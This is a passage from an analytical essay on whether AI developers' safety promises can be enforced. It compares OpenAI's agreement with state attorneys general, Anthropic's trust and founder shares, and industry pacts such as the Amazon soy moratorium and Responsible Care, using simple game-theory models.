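A year later, critics complained in an *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI had done the bare minimum to meet one condition. OpenAI had one year to give the charity's board a second member who did not also sit on the board of the business. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the charity's eleven directors still sit on both boards. OpenAI met the condition, although the complaint is a fair criticism of the condition itself.

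They also say that the memorandum requires the charity to staff its safety committee properly, and they doubt that it has done so. The memorandum has no such clause, and the closest one requires the business to lend the charity the people and resources it reasonably needs. If the attorneys general wanted a well-staffed committee, it would have been better to ask for a specific number of employees, just as supporters of the ARM deal in the British government could point to a specific number of jobs.

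Bonta's complaint casts doubt on how much the regular meetings achieved. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, OpenAI resisted giving information to the state despite having signed an agreement to keep the state informed.

### What makes enforcement work

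The arrangements differ most in who can change the promise and in what follows a breach:

| Promise | Can the company change it alone? | Who checks? | What can a breach bring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraft's statement about Somerdale | Yes | The Takeover Panel, afterwards | Public criticism |
| SoftBank's undertakings on ARM | No | The Panel, from written reports and, if it wishes, a supervisor | A court order |
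| A safety framework under SB 53 | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons | California's attorney general | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | No, but it can change some of the things it covers after giving notice | California's attorney general | A court case |

SoftBank and OpenAI both accepted binding terms while they still needed something. SoftBank wanted political support for buying a prized British company, and OpenAI wanted two attorneys general not to block its restructuring. The terms still bound each company after it got what it wanted. Governments will have fewer chances to secure such terms from a developer that began as an ordinary company, and if they miss one, they may not get another. Kraft, for example, had already bought Cadbury by the time anyone could fault it over its promise.

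OpenAI's appointment of a new director is the clearest case here of a company keeping an enforceable promise. The agreement required OpenAI to fill one seat by a set date, and anyone could see whether it had. But OpenAI gave up little by making the appointment, so this is weak evidence that it would keep to the same agreement if the safety committee tried to stop a valuable release. The conditions that critics say OpenAI has neglected, such as independent oversight and attention to safety, are also the hardest to measure.

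A regulator could probably enforce some of the AI developers' promises more usefully than others. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one could become a binding undertaking almost unchanged, with a start date, an end date and a log for a supervisor to inspect. To enforce a promise to pause until safeguards are "ready", someone outside the company would have to decide what counts as ready. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if its leaders came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but no supervisor could check whether they had come to believe that.

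## Can ownership and board structures bind a company?

A contract or law specifies what a company must do, while a board structure sets in advance who will decide. Although no supervisor can check what a company's leaders believe, someone can choose who those leaders are. The structure works best if they gain nothing when the company breaks its promise.

Changing the board moves the decision to people who would personally receive almost none of the company's gain from breaking its promise (G in the earlier formula), though the gain itself stays the same. These people, whom the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call mission guardians, are meant to be free of the temptation to break the promise. How well this works depends on who appoints the guardians, who can change their powers, and who can go to court if the company ignores them.

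### Ben & Jerry's independent directors

Fried and Reiter's main warning is based on the case of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it independent directors who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. These directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not easily remove them.

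For two decades any disagreements stayed private. Then in 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, worth almost $1 billion in total. Unilever's shares fell 8 percent in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, though many other things affect the share price of a company that size.

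In 2022 Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's independent directors and gave the brand's Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell its ice cream. Unilever later dismissed the brand's chief executive, and Ben & Jerry's alleged that it did so because he supported the brand's activism. Unilever also spun off its ice cream business, so it no longer controls the brand.

Like investment plans in years without a recession, the arrangement was largely untested during its twenty quiet years, when it cost Unilever little. Unilever overrode it about a year after it became expensive.

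The directors had secure seats and an agreement they could sue over, and lawsuits followed. But because Unilever still owned the business, it could grant a better license if the directors refused to renew an existing one.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had more formal power. The company began as a charity, and the charity's board controlled the business outright. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

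Altman returned without a court overturning his dismissal or anyone amending the charity's rules. The directors had the right to dismiss him, but the staff could leave for another company and take much of what made OpenAI valuable with them. Some employees were loyal to Altman, and many also owned equity that would have lost its value if OpenAI had collapsed.

It is unclear how far the episode tested a safety structure. Gioino writes that the board reportedly acted in part over safety, but an independent review that Stokel-Walker cites attributed the board's action to a breakdown in trust. Either way, the episode is evidence about whether a board can enforce an unpopular decision. An order to hold back a valuable model could be just as unpopular with people whose wealth depends on it.

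Fried argues that the directors achieved the reverse of their aim, as at Ben & Jerry's. They thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe company, but he stayed, while they and several leading safety researchers left. Most of the people who spoke to Kahn said OpenAI's safety team also found it harder to get computing power afterward. We can't know how the company would have treated safety if the board had done nothing, but the guardians clearly lost their influence by trying to remove Altman.

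### When is a veto worth the risk?

Guardians who expect others to overturn a decision may prefer not to make it. Suppose a veto that holds does an amount of good b, and a veto that others overturn does an amount of harm c, because the guardians lose their seats. Let q be the chance that the veto holds. Using it is then better than doing nothing if

qb > (1 − q)c, or equivalently q > c/(b + c).

If being overturned does twice as much harm as a successful veto does good, the guardians should act only when they think a veto has more than a two-thirds chance of succeeding. OpenAI's directors seem to have understood their own powers but misjudged what everyone else would do.

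Guardians are probably less likely to prevail when a decision would cost the company more, because employees and investors then have more reason to fight it. Guardians may therefore hold the company only to promises that cost it little. However, vetoing a very dangerous model would also do more good, which is a reason to accept a lower chance of success.

Outsiders learn little from the absence of a veto. The company may be behaving well because it knows the guardians would step in, or the guardians may have given up.

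### OpenAI after the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Two attorneys general obtained conditions that also let the charity's safety committee halt a release.

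Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks this protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mainly giving out grants. But she worries about the many directors who sit on both boards. With so much money to be made, she told Stokel-Walker, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The charity's stake also gives its directors a reason to want the share price to rise. If the business gains $100 billion in value, the foundation's 26 percent gains $26 billion. The directors can't pocket that money, but they can surely think of good uses for it, so a pause would have a cost even for a director who cares only about the charity's work.

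The two foundation directors who are not directors of the business are more independent. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano attends meetings of the business's board without a vote. Their independence is useful mainly if the committee is willing to act, because neither can vote on the business's board.

Fried told Gioino that Altman selected OpenAI's current board himself. That need not disqualify its members as guardians, since Ulysses also chose who would tie him up, though he gave his orders before he heard the Sirens. OpenAI's board took its present form after the dispute over how much power the guardians should have.

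Fried has a different worry. He thinks the foundation's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, and that although the present directors probably won't do anything drastic, future ones might. Investors have reason to fear that. Someone who wants OpenAI to keep its safety promises may be more troubled by his prediction about the present directors, because stopping a major release would be drastic.

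The conditions could also change. OpenAI needs the state's agreement to rewrite them, but Fried would not be surprised to see it ask if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Whether the commitment lasted would then depend on whoever was attorney general at the time.

### Anthropic's trust

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, which its founders chose rather than inherited from a charity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. This body would choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees now elect their successors.

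When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it added a second holder of special voting power alongside the trust. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, a company owned by the seven founders holds one share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, and the trust holds one share that elects a majority of the directors. Neither share carries a right to profits.

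Employees have a say as well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that they can sometimes decide a dispute over one of the trust's seats. The full board has seven:

| Seats | Who elects the directors | How others can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | No employee vote |
| 1, the "designated" seat | The trust | The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice, or its removal of the director without cause, and let employees decide |
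| 3 | The founders | If most founders can't agree, their share votes the way public shareholders do |

The trust's majority therefore depends on one seat that it does not fully control. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require an independent committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power makes it a "controlled company". Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

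OpenAI's employees got what they wanted in 2023 by threatening to resign, and Anthropic's employees can do so by voting. Their vote could help hold the company to a safety promise, since some of them joined because of one. But many also own stock, and the vote is most likely to matter in disputes where the company stands to lose a lot of money.

So far the trust has been slow to use its power. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and that the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

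The trust filled its fourth seat in April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Its directors then outnumbered the others for only a few weeks before Kreps left. They were not yet a majority in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The board approved that change, and the trust's directors did not prevent it.

### What can the trustees stop?

Reports differ on how much the trustees can do directly. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, states that they can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such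 as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The notice presumably gives the trust time to act through its directors, according to loops.

It isn't clear that a decision to release a dangerous model would reach those directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who has studied the filing, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such a decision to the board. The Responsible Scaling Policy does require the board and the trust to approve some risk reports, but that policy is voluntary. The trust can therefore have lasting influence over who oversees the company but little say over whether a particular model is released.

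The trustees would also need to know when to object. According to the filing, they have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office in October, when one seat was empty: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

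None of the four became known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Distinguished generalists may be harder to intimidate than researchers who hope to work in the industry again. But they would have to rely on experts to decide whether a model's safeguards are ready, and most of the experts who know the model work for Anthropic.

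### Who can get rid of the guardians?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. If a modest majority of stockholders could do this, they could take away the trustees' power when the trustees used it against them.

Fried thinks the investors' "kill switch" is the design's best feature. He expects trustees who fear removal to push the company somewhat in the direction they prefer but back off if investors strongly object, which would avoid another Ben & Jerry's. In the veto formula, the switch lowers q for the decisions investors hate most. Lowering q protects investors from reckless guardians, but it also weakens a promise to do something investors would hate.

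The strength of shareholders' power to end the trust depends on how many votes they need. According to 凤凰网, once the founders have given up control, the trust will continue until 85 percent of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it dissolves itself with the board's approval. Holders of slightly more than 15 percent could then block a shareholder vote to end it. If that is the threshold, the trustees would be safer than the critics feared and freer to defy investors than Fried hopes.

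At present the founders are the more important check. Their special share was new for Anthropic, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that it was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders' pressure. If the founders want to keep an expensive promise, they can now do so without fearing that investors will vote them out.

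The same share also protects founders who want to break a commitment. It fits Elster's remark that people in politics try to bind only others, since it restrains public shareholders but not the founders.

The founders also have a financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares and a stake of about 1.4 percent for each founder. Each stake would be worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected in October. Every founder has pledged to give away 80 percent, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

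The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days, and they can choose to end it after ten years. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so an outsider could not replace the whole board at once. The trust would matter much more then than it does now, but a promise about the next few generations of AI models will have to be kept while the founders are still in charge.

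### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's business. Anthropic's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

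Public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who give up profits. If an ordinary company withheld a finished model for a year, investors might sue its directors for neglecting shareholder value. Directors of a public benefit corporation can answer that the law required them to consider other people too.

The law is much harder to use against directors who put profit first. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance, and under Delaware's statute those suing a listed company must together own at least 2 percent of it or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. The people a promise to pause is supposed to protect have no such right. Even a shareholder who sues will probably lose if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and reached a decision that some person of sound judgment would approve.

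A board could pass that test whether it paused for a year or released the model immediately. The legal form makes an expensive promise easier to keep because it removes a penalty for keeping it, but it adds almost nothing to P, the penalty for breaking it.

A trust agreement can create firmer duties, but they also need someone to enforce them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that Anthropic itself can enforce the agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. These are mostly people who would profit if the trustees were too lenient, so they are unlikely to sue over leniency. By contrast, California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court on the public's behalf.

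### Should guardians have discretion?

All these guardians have wide discretion. Nobody told OpenAI's 2023 board what conduct should lead it to dismiss a chief executive, and nothing obliges Anthropic's trustees to defend any particular promise. Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

There is a good argument for taking the risk of letting a company's overseers use their judgment instead of binding them to fixed rules. Anthropic's first safety policy relied on thresholds that turned out to be ambiguous, and an overseer required to enforce it to the letter could have stopped work over a test that showed little about the danger. Rules can also be too lax because nobody can list every danger in advance, so it is useful that OpenAI's safety committee may halt a model that has met all of the company's own thresholds.

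Removing the profit motive addresses greed but not time inconsistency. Precommitment is supposed to take the later choice away, and guardians with no financial stake still have that choice. The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example wants what is best for the public and has no financial interest in construction, yet it still builds the levees once people have settled there. Guardians can go wrong in the same way.

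A trustee with no equity might accept Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pledge, that pausing alone would achieve little, and might be right to. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it adopted the pledge, and anyone who relied on the pledge was relying on Anthropic to resist that argument.

Choosing trustees who care deeply about safety doesn't fully solve the problem either. They may come to believe that safety depends on a careful company staying in the lead, and then they will see each release as regrettable but necessary.

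Another drawback of guardians, Fried warns, is that needing their approval can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left OpenAI and founded their own companies, and neither set up guardians of this kind. They may have doubted that guardians work, or simply wanted to stay in control.

A company can limit discretion without eliminating it. It could write down one specific promise, such as a minimum wait before it uses a new model to build the next one, and give only its guardians the power to waive it. They might have to publish their reasons and wait some weeks before the waiver took effect. The promise would work much like a loan covenant, which only the lender can waive.

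Guardians would also need less courage if only they could waive a company's promise. OpenAI's directors had to start a fight by dismissing a popular chief executive. These guardians could keep the promise in force by doing nothing, and the company would have to come to them for a waiver. Employees could still threaten to leave, and the guardians might give in, but they would have to sign the waiver themselves.

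## Can competitors bind one another?

Even overseers with no stake in a company's profits could agree with Anthropic that a company achieves little by pausing on its own. One remedy is for rivals to make a joint promise, so that no company falls behind by keeping its word.

A simple example shows how much this could help. Two companies each decide whether to pause or carry on, and each one's profit depends on what the other does:

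| A company's choice | Profit if the other pauses | Profit if the other carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 8 | 2 |
| Carry on | 10 | 5 |

Both companies do better if both pause than if both carry on. But each earns more by carrying on, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a company loses 2.5, in fines or lost trust, if it breaks a promise to pause. If only that company had promised and its rival carried on, it would gain 3 by breaking the promise, so it would break it. If both had promised and the rival was keeping its word, the company would gain only 2, so it would keep its promise. A penalty too small to enforce a promise made alone can therefore be enough to enforce a joint one.

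Each company also has to expect the other to comply. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing pays when

8p + 2(1 − p) > 10p + 5(1 − p) − 2.5,

which simplifies to p > 0.5. Two companies that doubt each other will both carry on, even though each would have paused if it had been sure of the other.

### The Amazon soy moratorium

Soy traders in Brazil kept a joint promise for almost twenty years. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a Greenpeace campaign about forest clearing for soy. Facing threats of boycotts, the companies that bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy agreed in 2006 not to buy or finance soy from newly cleared land. They planned a temporary ban but renewed it several times, and in 2016 everyone involved agreed to continue it indefinitely.

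*Revive Brazil's soy moratorium* (De Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026) describes the original agreement as covering land cleared after 2006. The cutoff later became July 2008, so the traders seem to have exempted about two years of clearing.

A single monitoring system checked individual properties for the whole industry, so every trader applied the same rule to each farm, and none had to rely on a rival's own account of what it was buying. Farmers could not get around the ban by selling soy from old fields to the strict buyers and soy from new fields to others.

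Before the moratorium, nearly a third of new soy fields in the Amazon directly replaced forest. Afterward, the share fell almost to zero. An earlier study that Rausch and colleagues cite estimates that the pact, in its first ten years, cut deforestation by 35 percent, or 1.8 million hectares, in areas where soy was likely to expand. Some of the clearing may have moved to other regions, such as the Cerrado savanna. Two of the organizations behind the new article, WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, also helped run the pact and defended it in court, so they are not neutral judges of its success.

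The traders gave up little soy by keeping the pact. Farmers had between 9.7 and 15 million hectares cleared before the cutoff, and the Amazon's soy area more than tripled while the pact was in force. The pact is good evidence that competitors can monitor one another for a long time, but weaker evidence that they will accept a large loss together.

### Why the traders left

Brazilian law lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20 percent of their land, while the soy moratorium penalized any clearing. Farmers' groups resented a private rule that was stricter than the law, and they won support in state legislatures. According to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026), a law restricting tax incentives for participating companies took effect in Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state, on January 1, 2026. Four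 days later the traders' association, Abiove, announced that it was withdrawing.

The incentives were worth about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year, the head of the state's soy producers' association said in Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry’s exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*. He was citing state estimates, and his association opposed the pact. But if the figure is roughly right, it shows how the law changed the traders' choice. The earlier formula for keeping a promise assumed a single gain from breaking it. A tax break worth T comes back every year, so with no other penalty a company keeps its promise only if

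T/(1 − d) ≤ dV/(1 − d), or T ≤ dV.

With d = 0.9, the traders' reputation for avoiding deforestation would have had to earn them at least 4.4 billion reais a year. Patience lets a company resist a single large temptation, but it helps little when the temptation recurs every year.

Abiove said individual companies could stay in the pact and forgo the tax breaks. By July no companies remained on the list of signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). A trader that stayed would have paid more tax than its rivals and had to refuse soy that they could buy. The joint promise had protected each company from that disadvantage only while the others kept it.

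Most of the companies still have their own public commitments to reduce deforestation. Rausch and colleagues expect these to work less well than the pact, because farmers can sell soy from cleared land to the least strict buyer, and companies may drop out one by one. They estimate that the end of the pact will cause another 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million.

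Soy producers dispute this. Their national association points out that deforestation alerts fell by 37.5 percent between August 2025 and May 2026 (quoted in Bouças, 2026, *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*). But the traders were still in the pact for half that period, and alerts for the whole Amazon cannot show how much forest farmers would have cleared if the pact had survived.

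### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, also investigated the traders and called the pact "anticompetitive" in 2025. A farmer who had legally cleared some forest found that nearly every buyer refused the crop under an agreement with the others. One lawsuit sought more than a billion reais for losses that farmers blamed on the moratorium.

Rausch and colleagues compared the prices farmers received in markets under the moratorium with those in nearby markets outside it. They found no systematic difference, which suggests that the traders were not using the pact to pay farmers less. This addresses only part of the complaint, because farmers whose crops the traders refuse do not benefit from the normal price.

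The accusation was hard to avoid because the moratorium worked by holding almost all buyers to one rule, and a buyers' cartel would need the same arrangement.

In August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the pact was constitutional and ordered CADE to close its proceedings (Richter 2026, *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*). Three justices dissented in part because they thought CADE should decide whether the pact was lawful. The court also upheld the states' power to withhold tax breaks from companies that joined. The traders had left seven months earlier. Abiove welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense (Sá Pessoa 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*).

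Another government has tried to make abandoning the pact more expensive. In June 2026 the US Trade Representative cited Mato Grosso's law in a decision that supports a 25 percent tariff on Brazil, arguing that states which punish companies for avoiding deforestation give Brazilian producers an unfair advantage.

### A pact without penalties

The American chemical industry made a joint promise with almost no enforcement. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public turned against the whole industry. Favorable opinion fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. In October 1989 the industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on safety and pollution that every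 member had to accept.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes an industry association's program that asked companies to carry out activities rather than achieve specific results. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets and could satisfy the waste-reduction rule by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress every year. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

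King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that about 3,600 plants had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and calculated

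relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

A positive result means a plant was dirtier than similar plants. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than other companies. In some models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. Few companies joined or left in those years, so this last test had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

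Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could cite real progress that had little to do with its promise, much as a firm with an easy climate target could report success.

Dirtier companies tended to join, which a later study tried to correct for. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent.

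King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution, because a common standard can hide the differences between companies. Without one, companies would respond to public anger in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once every company has signed up to the same standard, the worst performers look like the best and face less pressure to improve. The White House commitments have the same drawback, since OpenAI and Apple both signed them, although Wang and colleagues scored the two companies very differently.

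In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the chemical industry responded to the criticism by changing the program's leadership, bringing in outside inspectors and designing a way to discipline companies that fell short. His later research suggests that members became more likely to have systems that reduce toxic waste. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that compulsory outside certification, which began in 2005, had no statistically significant effect on average. Accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

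### Why some pacts held

King and Lenox contrast the chemical companies with American nuclear power operators, who also set up an industry body to police themselves. Its assessments had more force because the government's nuclear regulator could act on them. The industry body twice passed its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the arrangement highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

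The promise that AI developers made in Seoul in 2024, to publish safety frameworks, can be set beside these older pacts:

| Joint promise | Who could check it? | What could a violator lose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soy moratorium | One monitoring system for the whole industry | A farmer could lose most buyers, and a trader could lose customers | Direct clearing for soy fell almost to zero, until the traders left together |
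| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company checked itself | Membership, in theory | Members improved no faster than others |
| Nuclear operators' self-policing | The industry body and the regulator | Permission to operate | Fewer risks, in Rees's judgment |
| Seoul promise to publish frameworks | Anyone | Some reputation | 12 of 20 companies published one |

The two pacts with the best results had outside checks, and their members had something serious to lose. They also had few members, whereas the chemical association had about 180. In a small group, cheating is easier to notice, and one or two large members may care enough about the outcome to contribute more than their share. Nuclear operators also benefited from regulation that limited competition between them. With so few cases, we can't tell how much each of these features mattered.

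Outside pressure can also be withdrawn or reversed. The soy traders had good monitoring and a strong reason to please their customers, but the pact still failed once state governments offered them more to leave than customers offered them to stay.

Competitors find restraint easiest when they themselves are harmed by the lack of it. King gives the example of fishermen at Port Lincoln, Australia, who agreed to catch less and earned more, because the lobsters they left in the sea produced more lobsters. Chemical companies, by contrast, were mainly protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can do by changing public opinion even if its members' emissions stay the same.

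AI developers are somewhere between the two. A disaster caused by one company's model could turn the public against all of them, as the Bhopal disaster did with chemical makers, and their staff are exposed to the same dangers they say they are trying to protect the world from. But if the danger seems distant, a developer has more to gain this year from a reassuring joint statement than from a joint pause.

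### Could AI developers pause together?

The soy traders' pact left out a tenth of the market, but this did limited damage because a farmer thinking of clearing forest had few other buyers. AI developers have less room for holdouts, because a single company outside a joint pause could still build the dangerous model. That company would also have more reason to build it, since in the opening example a company earns the most (10) when it continues and its rival pauses. Some companies that signed in Seoul have not even published a document, so a pact that requires every serious developer to stop work looks ambitious.

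Competition law is also likely to be a harder problem for developers than for the soy traders, who kept buying more soy and could show that they had not pushed down its price. Developers that paused together would delay products that customers want, and each would know that its rivals were holding back too. A competition authority could reasonably ask whether safety was the real reason for the pause.

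Competitors may have more legal freedom to make a joint promise than to enforce it. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement, which is part of the reason the chemical association had so little power over its members.

A law would avoid most of these problems. If legislators adopted the waiting period that Amodei proposes, it would bind every company in their jurisdiction. The companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other, and the government would penalize violations. An exemption from competition law would do less, because it would let companies make a pact but leave them to enforce it.

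Developers who want a pact of their own would be wise to settle its legal status first. The Supreme Court ruled on the soy traders' pact only after the traders had given up on it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In the appendix to its current policy, Anthropic makes some promises conditional on what its competitors do. This protects the company from having to pause alone, but it must know what its competitors are doing.

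The opening example shows how quickly cooperation suffers when companies can't see one another clearly. Suppose outsiders discover a broken promise with probability q, so that a company expects to lose 2.5q by breaking one. Pausing then pays only if

p > 3 − 2.5q.

When discovery is certain, a company has to think its rival is at least 50 percent likely to pause. If nine out of ten violations are discovered, the required likelihood rises to 75 percent, and if only eight out of ten are, even certainty is not enough. The companies in the example are equally greedy and honest in all three cases, and only the chance of discovery changes.

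Honest mistakes can also end a pact. Suppose each company reviews its rivals every three months and each time has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a given rival has cheated. If a company abandons its promise whenever it reaches that conclusion, the promise has about an 81 percent chance of lasting a year when it depends on one honest rival (0.95⁴) and about a 16 percent chance when it depends on nine (0.95³⁶). Asking for an explanation before reacting reduces this danger but gives a real cheat more time.

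When Anthropic lacked evidence about its rivals, its old escape clause kept its safeguards in place by default. Its present policy allows it to continue development in that situation. Either rule is reasonable, depending on which mistake the company most wants to avoid, but the present one gives the public little protection if rivals keep their work secret.

Developers could start with joint promises about releases, which would be easier to keep because anyone can tell whether a company has released a model. Training takes place in private. The public learned of OpenAI's two-week pause in training from OpenAI itself, and a rival deciding whether to pause too would have had little other evidence. A promise about releases would not, however, address a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

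King and Lenox think effective self-regulation of private conduct may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can find out what a company is doing and have no stake in what they find. California officials and METR already receive some information about what developers do in private, but neither is currently responsible for telling one developer whether another has stopped training.

Rausch and colleagues suggest a way for an outsider to do something similar for soy. A 2023 decree allows Brazil's environment ministry to publish a list of rural properties with no deforestation since 2008, which any buyer could consult without inspecting the properties or agreeing on anything with other buyers. A regulator could publish the names of AI developers that it had confirmed were pausing, without revealing their technical secrets. It would be easier for the regulator to confirm that a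 training run had stopped than that a company's safeguards were ready, so developers whose pact relied on such a list would do better to promise to stop training runs.

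## How can an outsider estimate whether a company will keep its word?

A developer deciding whether to join a pause has to estimate how likely its rival is to keep its word. Job applicants, regulators and investors face the same problem, usually with less information. They can start from how often other organizations kept similar promises, then adjust for how this company differs.

### Reference class forecasting

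This approach is called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a set of finished cases that resemble the new one (the reference class), finds out how they ended, and only then asks how the new case differs. Most people instead study the plan and imagine how it will unfold, as the psychology students did to predict when they would hand in their theses.

Bent Flyvbjerg developed the method to forecast the cost and duration of large construction projects. As an invented example, suppose a government plans a $1 billion railway and finds records of twenty similar lines. Ten lines went over budget by 20 percent or less, and sixteen by 45 percent or less. If the government will accept a one-in-five chance of an overrun, it should budget $1.45 billion. It can set this budget without knowing what will go wrong. The promoters' belief that their line is different is a weak reason to budget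 less, because the promoters of the other twenty presumably believed the same about theirs.

Testing whether the method improves forecasts of large projects is tricky. Contractors who know about the extra $450 million may find ways to spend it, which would make the railway more expensive and the forecast look accurate. A fair test would compare two forecasts for the same projects, neither of which had been used to set a budget.

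In small experiments by Buehler and colleagues, considering past records eliminated students' excessive optimism but did not make observers' predictions more accurate than the students'.

### Turning a promise into a question

Suppose an AI developer called Larch announces in January 2027, "Before we release a model with dangerous hacking abilities, we will give independent experts 60 days to test its safeguards." A forecaster first has to restate this promise as a claim that will prove true or false by a certain date, such as "Through December 31, 2028, Larch will release no model above its published threshold for cyberattacks until an outside laboratory has had 60 days to test the safeguards."

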